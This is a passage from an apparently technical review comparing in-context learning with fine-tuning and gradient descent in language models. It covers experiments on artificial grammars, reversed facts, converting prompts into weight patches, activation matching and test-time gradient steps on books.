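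However, 200 passes over eight examples show the model 1,600 examples in total, while a prompt shows it each example once. SST-2 and RTE have two labels each, so accuracies of 0.49 and 0.36 are no better than guessing. A useful optimiser would have stopped earlier or taken smaller steps. Gradient descent doesn't inherently need hundreds of examples, since fine-tuning with tuned settings on sixteen examples nearly matched prompting in the word tasks of Skianis and Likas.

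Training until convergence is a reasonable way to test the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fully fitting the demonstrations. The results count against that claim, and *IA2* (2025), which also trained to convergence, found that activations didn't match either. These results are much weaker evidence about the claim that a prompt resembles one gradient step per demonstration. Measuring the distance between the fine-tuned and prompted outputs after every training step could test both claims. The step count and learning rate that fit best on some tasks should then also fit on others.

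Stopping fine-tuning too early can also make a comparison unfair. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that some studies found prompting better after fine-tuning for only one to five passes over the training data. They trained for 50 passes and used the results from the best one.

### Learning an artificial language

Another weakness of classification datasets is that the task, or even the test questions, may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by teaching models artificial languages. A grammar generates strings of digits by repeatedly replacing symbols. For example, one symbol might become "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. They tested 18 open models from six families, supplying between 1 and 1,024 strings either as training data or in a prompt without instructions.

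The test compares a model's loss on new valid strings with its loss on strings made invalid by a single edit. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. At equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting in most models, while prompting came close in three.

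Researchers also tested the models on five related languages, made by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on these languages, and both worked well only on the closest one.

Ghosh and colleagues compared how prompting and fine-tuning generalise by correlating their losses on the same test strings. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall with more examples. Some strings are probably harder for any learner, so a positive correlation doesn't indicate a shared algorithm. The decline is also hard to interpret because fine-tuning improved faster than prompting in most models, so the comparison was increasingly between a good learner and a mediocre one. Comparing the two methods at equal AUC would remove this problem, and correlating the losses of two fine-tuning runs with different settings would show how high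 the correlation can be for the same algorithm.

Two other differences are more informative. Replacing the digits with tokens that barely appear in pretraining data harmed prompting much more than fine-tuning, although the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning also typically worked best after several passes over the examples (a median of 7.5 for Llama-2 and 37 for Llama-3), but repeating them in a prompt made the results worse. If reading a demonstration were equivalent to one gradient step on it, reading it again should be like a second pass. Ghosh and colleagues point out that repeats use up space that new examples could fill. Repeated text might also encourage a model to copy.

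### Reversing a fact

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and finetuning on made-up facts, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset had 3,600 training sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the name from options that included three wrong names.

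The model answered almost all of these questions correctly with the entire dataset in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on it, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model chose names that had appeared after descriptions in training, whatever the question. We would expect this from gradient descent on next-token loss, which makes the training targets more probable in the contexts where they appeared and can also make them more probable in similar contexts.

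Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on other datasets. It was weaker for reversing 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but clear for syllogisms. On a larger dataset describing 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names, fine-tuning managed some reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the answer. Prompting was only slightly better when the model knew just one fact about a category. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some kinds of question, including syllogisms.

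These results refute the claim that a prompt always has the same effect as fine-tuning on its text with next-token loss. They are less relevant to gradient descent on demonstrations, because most of the datasets contain facts rather than input-label pairs. A prompted model can look up the relevant sentence in the prompt and use a general ability to reverse statements, while a fine-tuned model has to recall the sentence from its weights.

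In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the data, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrities and often better on the invented categories. The result therefore depends heavily on the training targets, since gradient descent can store the reversed facts if the loss includes them.

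They also ran a preliminary experiment with actual demonstrations of an invented procedure, which transformed mathematical expressions by rules loosely resembling differentiation. Prompting performed better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its performance changed little as they added more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

### Rival accounts of in-context learning

Suppose that a prompted model doesn't run gradient descent. The main alternatives explain different parts of the evidence.

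The demonstrations may only help the model recognise a task it learned in pretraining. This could explain why a handful of film reviews can be enough, since the model has already learned what makes a review positive. It could also explain why phrases like "Think step by step" improve answers without any demonstrations, an effect that Shen and colleagues say gradient descent can't fully account for.

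Xie and colleagues, in work that Shen and colleagues summarise, describe in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. The model considers possible tasks $\tau$ and weights each one's answer by its probability given the context $C$:

$$p(y \mid C, x) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid C)\; p(y \mid x, \tau)$$

Suppose sentiment classification starts with a probability of 1%, and every demonstration is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives. Its probability rises to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% after one, two, three and four demonstrations. Accuracy could therefore jump early and then level off, as it did for prompting in some of the experiments. Task recognition is the special case in which the model has already learned all the possible tasks.

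The model might also compress the demonstrations into a task vector, a compact activation that represents the task and that later layers apply to the query. This account describes where the model stores the result, so it is compatible with gradient descent. In the one-weight regression, the fitted weight of 0.6 is a compact summary of the demonstrations, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. Likewise, Bayesian inference describes which answer the model should reach, and the model may reach it by running an optimiser. The large regression models of Akyürek and colleagues matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty, which is also the Bayesian answer when the weights and noise are normally distributed.

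Most of the observed mismatches also have an explanation in terms of a different optimiser:

| Mismatch | Rival account it favours | Optimiser that could also produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting depends more on order | None clearly. Bayesian inference over independent examples ignores order, and a recognised task shouldn't change with it | Online gradient descent with large steps |
| Prompting needs fewer examples of familiar tasks | Task recognition, or Bayesian inference that favours familiar tasks | Gradient descent with fewer or better-scaled steps |
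| The most probable words differ | Task recognition, weakly, since demonstrations reveal the permitted answers | The same optimiser with another learning rate |
| Prompting is worse on new languages and rare tokens | Task recognition | A few steps instead of 50 passes |
| Repeated examples don't help prompting | Task recognition or a task vector, since repeats add nothing about the task | A fixed number of steps on the average loss |
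| Prompting can reverse stated facts | None of the three directly. Looking up the sentence explains it better than a compact vector | Gradient descent on a loss that includes the reversals |

Task recognition can't be the whole explanation, because models in the artificial-language study scored above chance on grammars they had never seen. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of words from a random walk on a grid, where each position had a randomly assigned word. The activations came to reflect the grid, and the models could continue the walk, but they struggled to use the grid for a new task. The models had learned something specific to the prompt, though apparently in a form with limited uses.

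Reversed labels are a more direct test of recognition. If the demonstrations call good films "Negative" and bad ones "Positive", a model that only recognises the task as sentiment classification will keep using the normal labels, while one that learns from the examples will switch. Ghosh and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at following reversed labels. This counts against pure recognition, but both Bayesian inference and gradient descent can produce the switch.

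Changing the label of a single demonstration could distinguish a gradient step from a shift in the probabilities of two known tasks. With a gradient step, the change has its largest effect on predictions for queries similar to that demonstration. In a linear model, the prediction for a query whose dot product with the demonstration is 0.9 moves nine times as far as the prediction for one whose dot product is 0.1. If the demonstrations only alter the probabilities of the two tasks, the effect on a query depends on how much the tasks' answers to it differ, not on its similarity to the changed demonstration.

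Attention can also produce an effect that depends on similarity by averaging the labels of similar examples. To distinguish this from gradient descent, one could add a demonstration that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty, but whose label differs from the right answer to the query. For example, a clearly bad film labelled "Negative" could precede a query about a good film. The error on the new demonstration is close to zero, so a gradient step would hardly change the answer. Averaging labels would make "Negative" more probable. Bayesian inference would make "Positive" more probable if the model was still unsure of the task, and otherwise leave the answer almost unchanged.

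## Writing the context into the weights as a test

If demonstrations act like a weight update, researchers should be able to apply that update, remove the demonstrations and get the same answers. For the sentiment prompt, they would change the weights once and then give the model new reviews without any examples. Unlike comparing two activation changes, this directly tests the effect of a proposed update.

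The test must use new reviews because a rank-one patch always reproduces a context's effect on the one query it was computed for. Gradient descent would give a single update for all queries, so if the gradient-descent account is right, a fixed update should also work for queries that weren't used to compute it. Algebra doesn't guarantee that such an update exists.

The conclusion a result supports depends on how researchers obtain the update. One way is to fit it to the activations or outputs the model produces with the context present. If the fitted update works on new queries, one weight change can reproduce the context's effect. The gradient-descent account requires this, but other accounts might too, since a fixed weight change could also work by selecting a task the model already knows. If the update fails, changes to the chosen matrices may be unable to reproduce the effect, or the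 fitting method may be poor.

Researchers can also compute the update by gradient descent on the context itself, without using the model's prompted behaviour. If the updated model then behaved like the prompted one, that would be much better evidence that prompting resembles gradient descent. A mismatch would count against the chosen loss, weights and number of steps, but other choices might still work.

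### One patch fitted to many queries

Dherin and colleagues fit a fixed patch by least squares. For each of $K$ calibration queries, they record the attention output without the context, $a_k$, and the context-induced change, $d_k$. They then look for the matrix $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \Delta\, a_k - W d_k \rVert^2$$

According to *Transmuting prompts into weights*, the solution is unique if the matrix $\sum_k a_k a_k^{\top}$ has an inverse, and it is then

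$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_k W d_k\, a_k^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_k a_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the attention outputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ needed the corrections $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and one matrix supplied both. Suppose a third query has the attention output $(1, 0)$ and needs the correction $(1, 0)$. No matrix can supply all three corrections, because the third attention output is halfway between the other two, so any matrix that is right for those two maps it to $(0.5, 1)$. The least-squares matrix has rows $(0.67, 0.5)$ and $(0.67, -1)$. It gets all three corrections somewhat wrong, giving $(1.17, -0.33)$, $(0.17, 1.67)$ and $(0.67, 0.67)$.

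More generally, a patch can exactly fit as many queries as the attention output has entries, provided the attention outputs for those queries are linearly independent. This is true whatever effect the context had, so only the error on queries that weren't used to fit the patch is informative.

Dherin and colleagues ran this test on a one-block transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted patches to between 1 and 100 queries and tested each patch on 100 others with the same context. Patches fitted to few queries overfitted. As the number of queries grew, the gap in error between fitted and held-out queries narrowed, and the patched model's held-out error approached that of the original model with the context.

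Linear regression is a favourable case for this test because, for a given set of demonstrations, the correct answer is a linear function of the query. The effect of the context in an accurate model is therefore likely to be close to linear too. The result shows that a fixed patch can capture this effect, but not which algorithm the model uses.

### Exact conversion without the softmax

In linear attention, a fixed weight update can exactly reproduce the demonstrations' effect on every query. The demonstrations add $\big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\big)q$ to a head's output, and the matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query. The query also can't affect the demonstrations' keys and values in any layer, so one can compute the matrix once per layer, store it and delete the demonstrations. The outputs stay the same if the query keeps its original position number.

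The conversion by Chen and colleagues, which stores the demonstrations' contribution in an added matrix, relies on this property. *IA2* notes that the conversion replaces the softmax with a kernel approximation, so it is exact for an ordinary transformer only after that replacement. The conversion also works with untrained weights, so it isn't evidence of gradient descent.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, work out what the softmax changes. For a demonstration token with key $k$ and value $v$, choose any reference query vector $q_0$. The token's contribution before normalisation is then exactly

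$$e^{q \cdot k}\, v = e^{q_0 \cdot k}\, v + e^{q_0 \cdot k}\, \varphi\big((q - q_0) \cdot k\big)\, v k^{\top} (q - q_0), \qquad \varphi(x) = \frac{e^x - 1}{x}$$

This has the form of a constant plus a weight matrix applied to $q - q_0$, but the coefficient $\varphi$ changes with the query. For scalars with $k = v = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, $\varphi$ is 1.72 when $q = 1$ and 3.19 when $q = 2$. A fixed edit can use only one value of $\varphi$. If it uses 1.72, the contribution at $q = 2$ is 4.44 instead of 7.39. The softmax's normalising sum changes with the query in the same way.

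Chlon and Huang describe a prompt as a weight update whose step sizes depend on the query, and a fine-tuned model as a model with a fixed update. The accuracy lost by using a fixed update depends on how much the query vectors vary, so it can only be determined by experiment on the model in question.

### Turning instructions into weights

*Transmuting prompts into weights* extends the least-squares patch to Gemma 3 1B. The method patches the layers in order, so each fit accounts for the patches in earlier layers. It uses example texts that are consistent with an instruction. At each layer, it compares the attention outputs of the original model, run with the instruction, and the partly patched model, run without it. The average difference becomes a vector that the layer always adds, and a least-squares fit gives the change to the MLP matrix. The method also penalises large matrices and applies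 only a fraction of each update at a time.

The patched model then had to do the task without the instruction:

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary, 16 entries | 100% | 98% |
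| Invented dictionary, 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The patches for arithmetic needed only ten examples. When the task was to rewrite toxic sentences politely, 6.2% of the patched model's outputs were still toxic, compared with 6.7% of the prompted model's. However, the patched model's outputs were less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites, scoring 62.2 compared with 68.1.

The paper describes the results on translation and capitals as "highly comparable" to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals. In the dictionary results, accuracy also fell significantly when the test questions followed a different template from the examples used to compute the patch. The fixed update therefore captured part of the prompt's effect along with features of particular sentences.

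These prompts mostly contained instructions, without labelled examples for gradient descent, so the experiments are more relevant to whether a context can become a weight change at all than to whether that change matches gradient descent. The added vector is the same for every query, so testing it without the matrix would show how much of the effect is a general signal about the task. If the vector were enough, task recognition would explain the result as well as learning from the prompt would.

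### Training a model to match its prompted activations

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu first compared prompting with fine-tuning to convergence on the same demonstrations. They used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 16 to 36 layers and measured the cosine similarity between the two methods' attention outputs at the positions where the model produces its answer. The outputs were more similar in the first and last layers and misaligned in the middle ones.

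They then used the prompted activations as a training target. For each training example, they gave the model the other examples as demonstrations and recorded its attention outputs at every layer as it generated an answer. They then removed the demonstrations and trained small low-rank additions to the query, key and output matrices so that the attention outputs matched the recorded ones. This stage used no correct answers other than those in the demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers can follow.

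With four examples per task, Qwen3-4B reached these accuracies:

| Task | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| True-or-false reasoning | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Algebra | 60.4% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 55.3% |
| Science questions | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

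Matching before fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone on every task in the table. On SST-2, it also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.22 to 0.06. The reported results for each trained method use the best of three learning rates, which may favour these methods over prompting.

Matching succeeded on most tasks, which shows that a fixed, low-rank weight change can reproduce much of a context's effect on new questions in a softmax model. Gradient descent found this change, but the loss required the prompted model's activations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples produced a different, usually less accurate model.

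Mishra and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods changed the weights. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain perpendicular unit vectors that span two updates of rank $r$, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_1^{\top} U_2 \rVert_F^2$$

which ranges from 0 for perpendicular updates to 1 for updates with the same span. Updates from fine-tuning alone had almost no overlap with those from matching. Updates from matching followed by fine-tuning overlapped with matching alone by 39% on average. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning alone practically can't reach the weight changes that matching finds.

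The measurements don't establish that. Two random subspaces of rank 8 in 2,000 dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.4%, and very different weight changes can have the same effect on the relevant queries. The 39% is also unsurprising, because the second stage of training starts from the matched weights. The overlap between two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random starting points would be a useful baseline.

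Another comparison suggests that matching activations isn't always necessary. The researchers trained small Llama models to match the prompted model's output probabilities instead. On school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning gave 28.2% accuracy, matching activations and then fine-tuning on the same generated answers gave 30.3%, and matching probabilities gave 36.1%. On SST-2, matching activations first did better than matching probabilities, with 64.7% against 55.9%. Both ways of learning from the prompted model were therefore useful, and the better one depended on the task.

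### Measuring a context and an update in bits

Activations aren't the only way to compare a prompt with a weight change. Chlon and Huang use the number of bits each saves when predicting a held-out answer. If a context raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.5, it saves one bit. They prove that the average saving, from a prompt or from fine-tuning, has three parts:

$$\text{bits saved} = \text{information stored about the answer} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

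Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations about answers. Suppose half of reviews are positive, but without demonstrations the model gives "Positive" and "Negative" a probability of only 1/8 each. Demonstrations, even with random labels, can save up to two bits by raising both probabilities to 1/2. Recognising the sentiment of the review can save up to one more bit. Decoding loss is the number of bits lost because the model doesn't use its stored information well.

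The equation holds for any mechanism, so it can't show whether prompting is gradient descent. A prompt and an update could also save the same number of bits while making different predictions. The equation is useful for choosing between a prompt and an update. Chlon and Huang derive limits on how many bits each can save, so measuring only one is sometimes enough to choose. In a small regression transformer, these limits decided 25 of 64 comparisons, all correctly.

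They also give a minimum size for any fixed replacement of a context. If the model's answers carry $I$ bits about the context, a replacement that reproduces those answers to within $\varepsilon$ bits must store at least $I - \varepsilon$ bits. They checked this in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using tables of four facts with eight possible values each. Each table contained 12 bits, but GPT-2's answers reflected only 5.14 of them. Every replacement that stored fewer than 5.14 bits reproduced the answers with at least the predicted error. The replacements were shortened prompts, so the check illustrates the theorem but doesn't test a weight update.

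The direct comparisons in GPT-2 are more informative about gradient descent. On 64-token passages of Shakespeare, taking one step of Adam on each passage improved predictions of other passages more than putting the passages in the prompt. After four passages, which all fitted in the prompt, the advantage was 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. When the task was to continue a passage from its first few words, prompting did much better than light fine-tuning. On 512-token documents, the loss was 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token with prompting, compared with 2.91 to 6.64 after one or four passes of fine-tuning. Sixteen passes reduced the fine-tuning loss to between 0.23 and 0.36.

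Matching the prompt would therefore take fewer training steps on Shakespeare and more on recall. This is evidence that, at least in GPT-2, no single number of steps makes training equivalent to prompting across tasks.

### Gradient steps while reading a document

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tests whether gradient steps on a text add anything to what a model already gets from reading it. Saka splits each book into 128-token chunks and records the model's loss on each chunk, with the preceding 2,048 tokens as context. After each chunk, one step of gradient descent on that loss updates the output matrices of the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. Saka resets the weights to their original values before the next book.

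The reduction in loss depended strongly on the type of model:

| Model | Type | Books | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax attention | 98 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax attention | 20 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax attention | 20 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid linear attention | 20 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid linear attention | 10 | 0.8% |
| Nemotron-Diffusion-8B | Diffusion | 10 | 8% |
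| DiffusionGemma-26B | Diffusion | 10 | 20% |

Diffusion models learn to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right, so their losses aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. Saka also had to lower the learning rate and limit the size of the updates for the diffusion models, because training otherwise diverged.

The gradient steps reduced the loss more than a longer context did. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats per token with the short context and 3.091 with 32,000 tokens. Adding gradient steps to the short context lowered the loss to 2.922. If softmax attention were already making an equivalent update, one would expect the explicit steps to help less. However, a second gradient step can also help after a first, so the additional gain doesn't prove that attention and gradient descent work differently.

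### Does the recurrent state already adapt?

In the hybrid models, three quarters of the blocks replace softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that stores earlier text in a matrix $S$. In simplified form, each token updates the matrix by

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1} k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

This is a gradient step on $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$ with learning rate $\beta_t$. Saka argues that the recurrent state therefore already performs the adaptation that the explicit steps would add.

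The explanation is plausible, but the two updates have different objectives. The recurrent state learns to recall value vectors from keys, while the explicit steps train late MLP layers to predict the next word. One doesn't necessarily make the other unnecessary just because both are gradient steps.

Another problem is that a hybrid's recurrent state could hardly supply information from text outside the 2,048-token window. Saka recomputed the window for every chunk without stored activations, so the state presumably restarted each time, while the updated MLP weights accumulated information from the whole book. In Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was about 0.13 nats in the first tenth of a book and 0.24 in the last. A restarted state might still explain why a hybrid doesn't need the early gain.

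The hybrids also started with a lower loss. Dividing the reported gains by the percentages gives about 2.4 nats per token for both hybrids, against 2.8 to 3.1 for the softmax models. Newer training data or better predictions of ordinary prose might have left less to correct. Saka treats Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B as a controlled comparison because they have a similar size, tokeniser and training generation, but they come from different releases and may differ in more than their attention layers. If their tokenisers differ, their losses per token aren't comparable.

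The learning rate is a less likely explanation. At the rate that worked best for the Qwen softmax models, Qwen3.5-4B's weights moved about five times as far as Qwen3-4B's and its predictions got worse. But three lower rates improved its predictions by at most 0.012 nats. The best layers to update might still differ in a hybrid model.

A more direct test would be to clear the recurrent state more often while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If Saka's explanation is right, gradient steps should then help the hybrid more. A useful control would be to start each book with weights adapted to a different book. If most of the gain remained, the steps would mainly be adjusting instruction-tuned models to prose in general, which Chlon and Huang would count as prior repair.

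### Why the updated weights failed at retrieval

Lower loss on a document didn't mean that the model could answer questions about it. Saka updated models' weights with gradient steps on a whole document, then had the models answer questions with only its last 2,048 tokens in the prompt. On a version of RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long texts, Qwen3-4B scored 84% with the full document in its prompt, 32% with only the end, and 31% with the end and updated weights. The 27-billion-parameter hybrid scored 87%, 40% and 38% in the same three conditions. Other benchmarks gave similar results.

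According to Saka, the steps shift a model's outputs towards the document's vocabulary and style, while retrieval requires a link between a particular question and its answer. This fits the outer-product formula, in which a step has little effect on inputs unlike the training input. A question may give the MLP a quite different input from the sentence that contains its answer, whereas many steps in similar directions reinforce frequent words and stylistic patterns. In these benchmarks, each step also covered 512 tokens, and the relevant sentence might be only a few per cent of them.

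Stronger training could store individual facts, but it also made the model perform worse on another task. After 20 passes over a single invented fact, Qwen3-4B recalled it every time in the original wording and half the time when the question was rephrased. With the fact in the prompt, recall was 83%. Writing 30 facts into the weights in sequence reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 48.5%, largely because it stopped marking its final answers in the required format.

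Saka also trained models on four demonstrations of a legal multiple-choice task. Accuracy without a prompt fell from 73% to 72% for the larger model and stayed at 58% for the smaller one. This result may not count against the gradient-descent account, because demonstrations in the prompt reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 69.0% to 66.5%, so there may have been no benefit for the weights to reproduce.

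An experiment with hidden rules about triples of numbers is more informative, because putting the rule in the prompt clearly helped. With the rule in its prompt, Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.85. After 20 passes of training on the text of the rule, the model could recite it perfectly, but its AUC without the prompt was 0.50, which is chance. Saka then trained the same MLP matrices to match the judgments the model made with the rule in its prompt. This gave an AUC of 0.86 in 20 games, close to the 0.88 from prompting in those games. A low-rank update did about as well over 100 games, and the method also worked in a hybrid model.

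A fixed weight change could therefore reproduce the prompt's effect, but gradient descent on the prompt's text had a different effect. Next-token training with those settings was thus not equivalent to prompting on this task. The result might differ if the prompt contained labelled demonstrations instead of a rule, because gradient descent could then train directly on the answers.
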